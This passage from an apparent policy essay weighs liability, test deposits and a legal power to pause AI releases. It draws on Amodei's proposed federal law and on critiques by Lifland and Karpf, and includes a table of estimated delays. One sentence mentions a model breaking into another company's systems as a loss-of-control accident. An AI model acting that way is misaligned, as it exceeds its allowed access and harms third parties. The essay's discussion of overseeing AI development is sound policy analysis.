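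The running example supports this combination. Raising the lab's share of the harm from 10% to 50% would make it act on an alarm, but it still wouldn't wait for the test. A company also can't pay more than it is worth. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, report that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. A company of that size could pay for at most a tenth of a $15 trillion harm. A court would also have to trace the harm to the model and to the company's carelessness, which would be difficult after a biological attack.

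Liability may work better for smaller accidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. AI companies already face lawsuits over loss of control, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks. For the largest harms, a deposit that a lab loses if it skips a required test, like the one Tan proposes, has the advantage that it can be collected before a catastrophe happens.

### A legal power to require a pause

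A law can reduce the risk of pre-emption by binding a lab's rivals, which one company's promise can't do. Suppose there is a 40% chance that an American rival releases first and an independent 10% chance that a foreign one does. The chance that at least one does is 46%, so the lab in the running example should release now. If a law made every American lab wait for the same test, only the 10% risk would remain, and waiting would be worth 5.9.

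*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the five elements of the federal law Amodei proposed in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The government could also block releases, internal use and training that posed an unacceptable risk, through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. States could still pass stricter laws in most areas.

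Lifland, responding for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomes most of this but considers it too weak. The group uses a model to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days, required by law from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
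| Anthropic's trial waiting period of 14 days, if it continued | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

By the same model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges. They measure how much later powerful AI would arrive, so they don't show how useful a delay would be for testing a particular model. A six-week pause could settle an unclear test result even if it hardly changed when AI automates research.

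Because the science of risk assessment is too immature, Lifland also doubts that a government could block a model without making contested judgements. He would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh their own risks and benefits. But he prefers caps on the computing power companies use for AI research, which officials could enforce without first agreeing whether a model was dangerous.

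Karpf's objection is more basic. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that the industry shouldn't shape its own regulation and that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf was writing in September, before Amodei proposed letting the government block models. That power answers part of the objection, since officials would make the final decision. But if companies write the tests and the exceptions, they can still influence which models officials have grounds to block. Karpf cites Lina Khan's suggestion that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, could enforce existing rules more aggressively.

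A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. Amodei considers a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China, and resume as slowly as the competition allowed if the talks failed. The slowdown he considers necessary is far longer than the American lead, but a dangerous-capability test may take only weeks. If foreign rivals are at least six months behind, American labs can all wait for the same required ten-week test and keep their lead.
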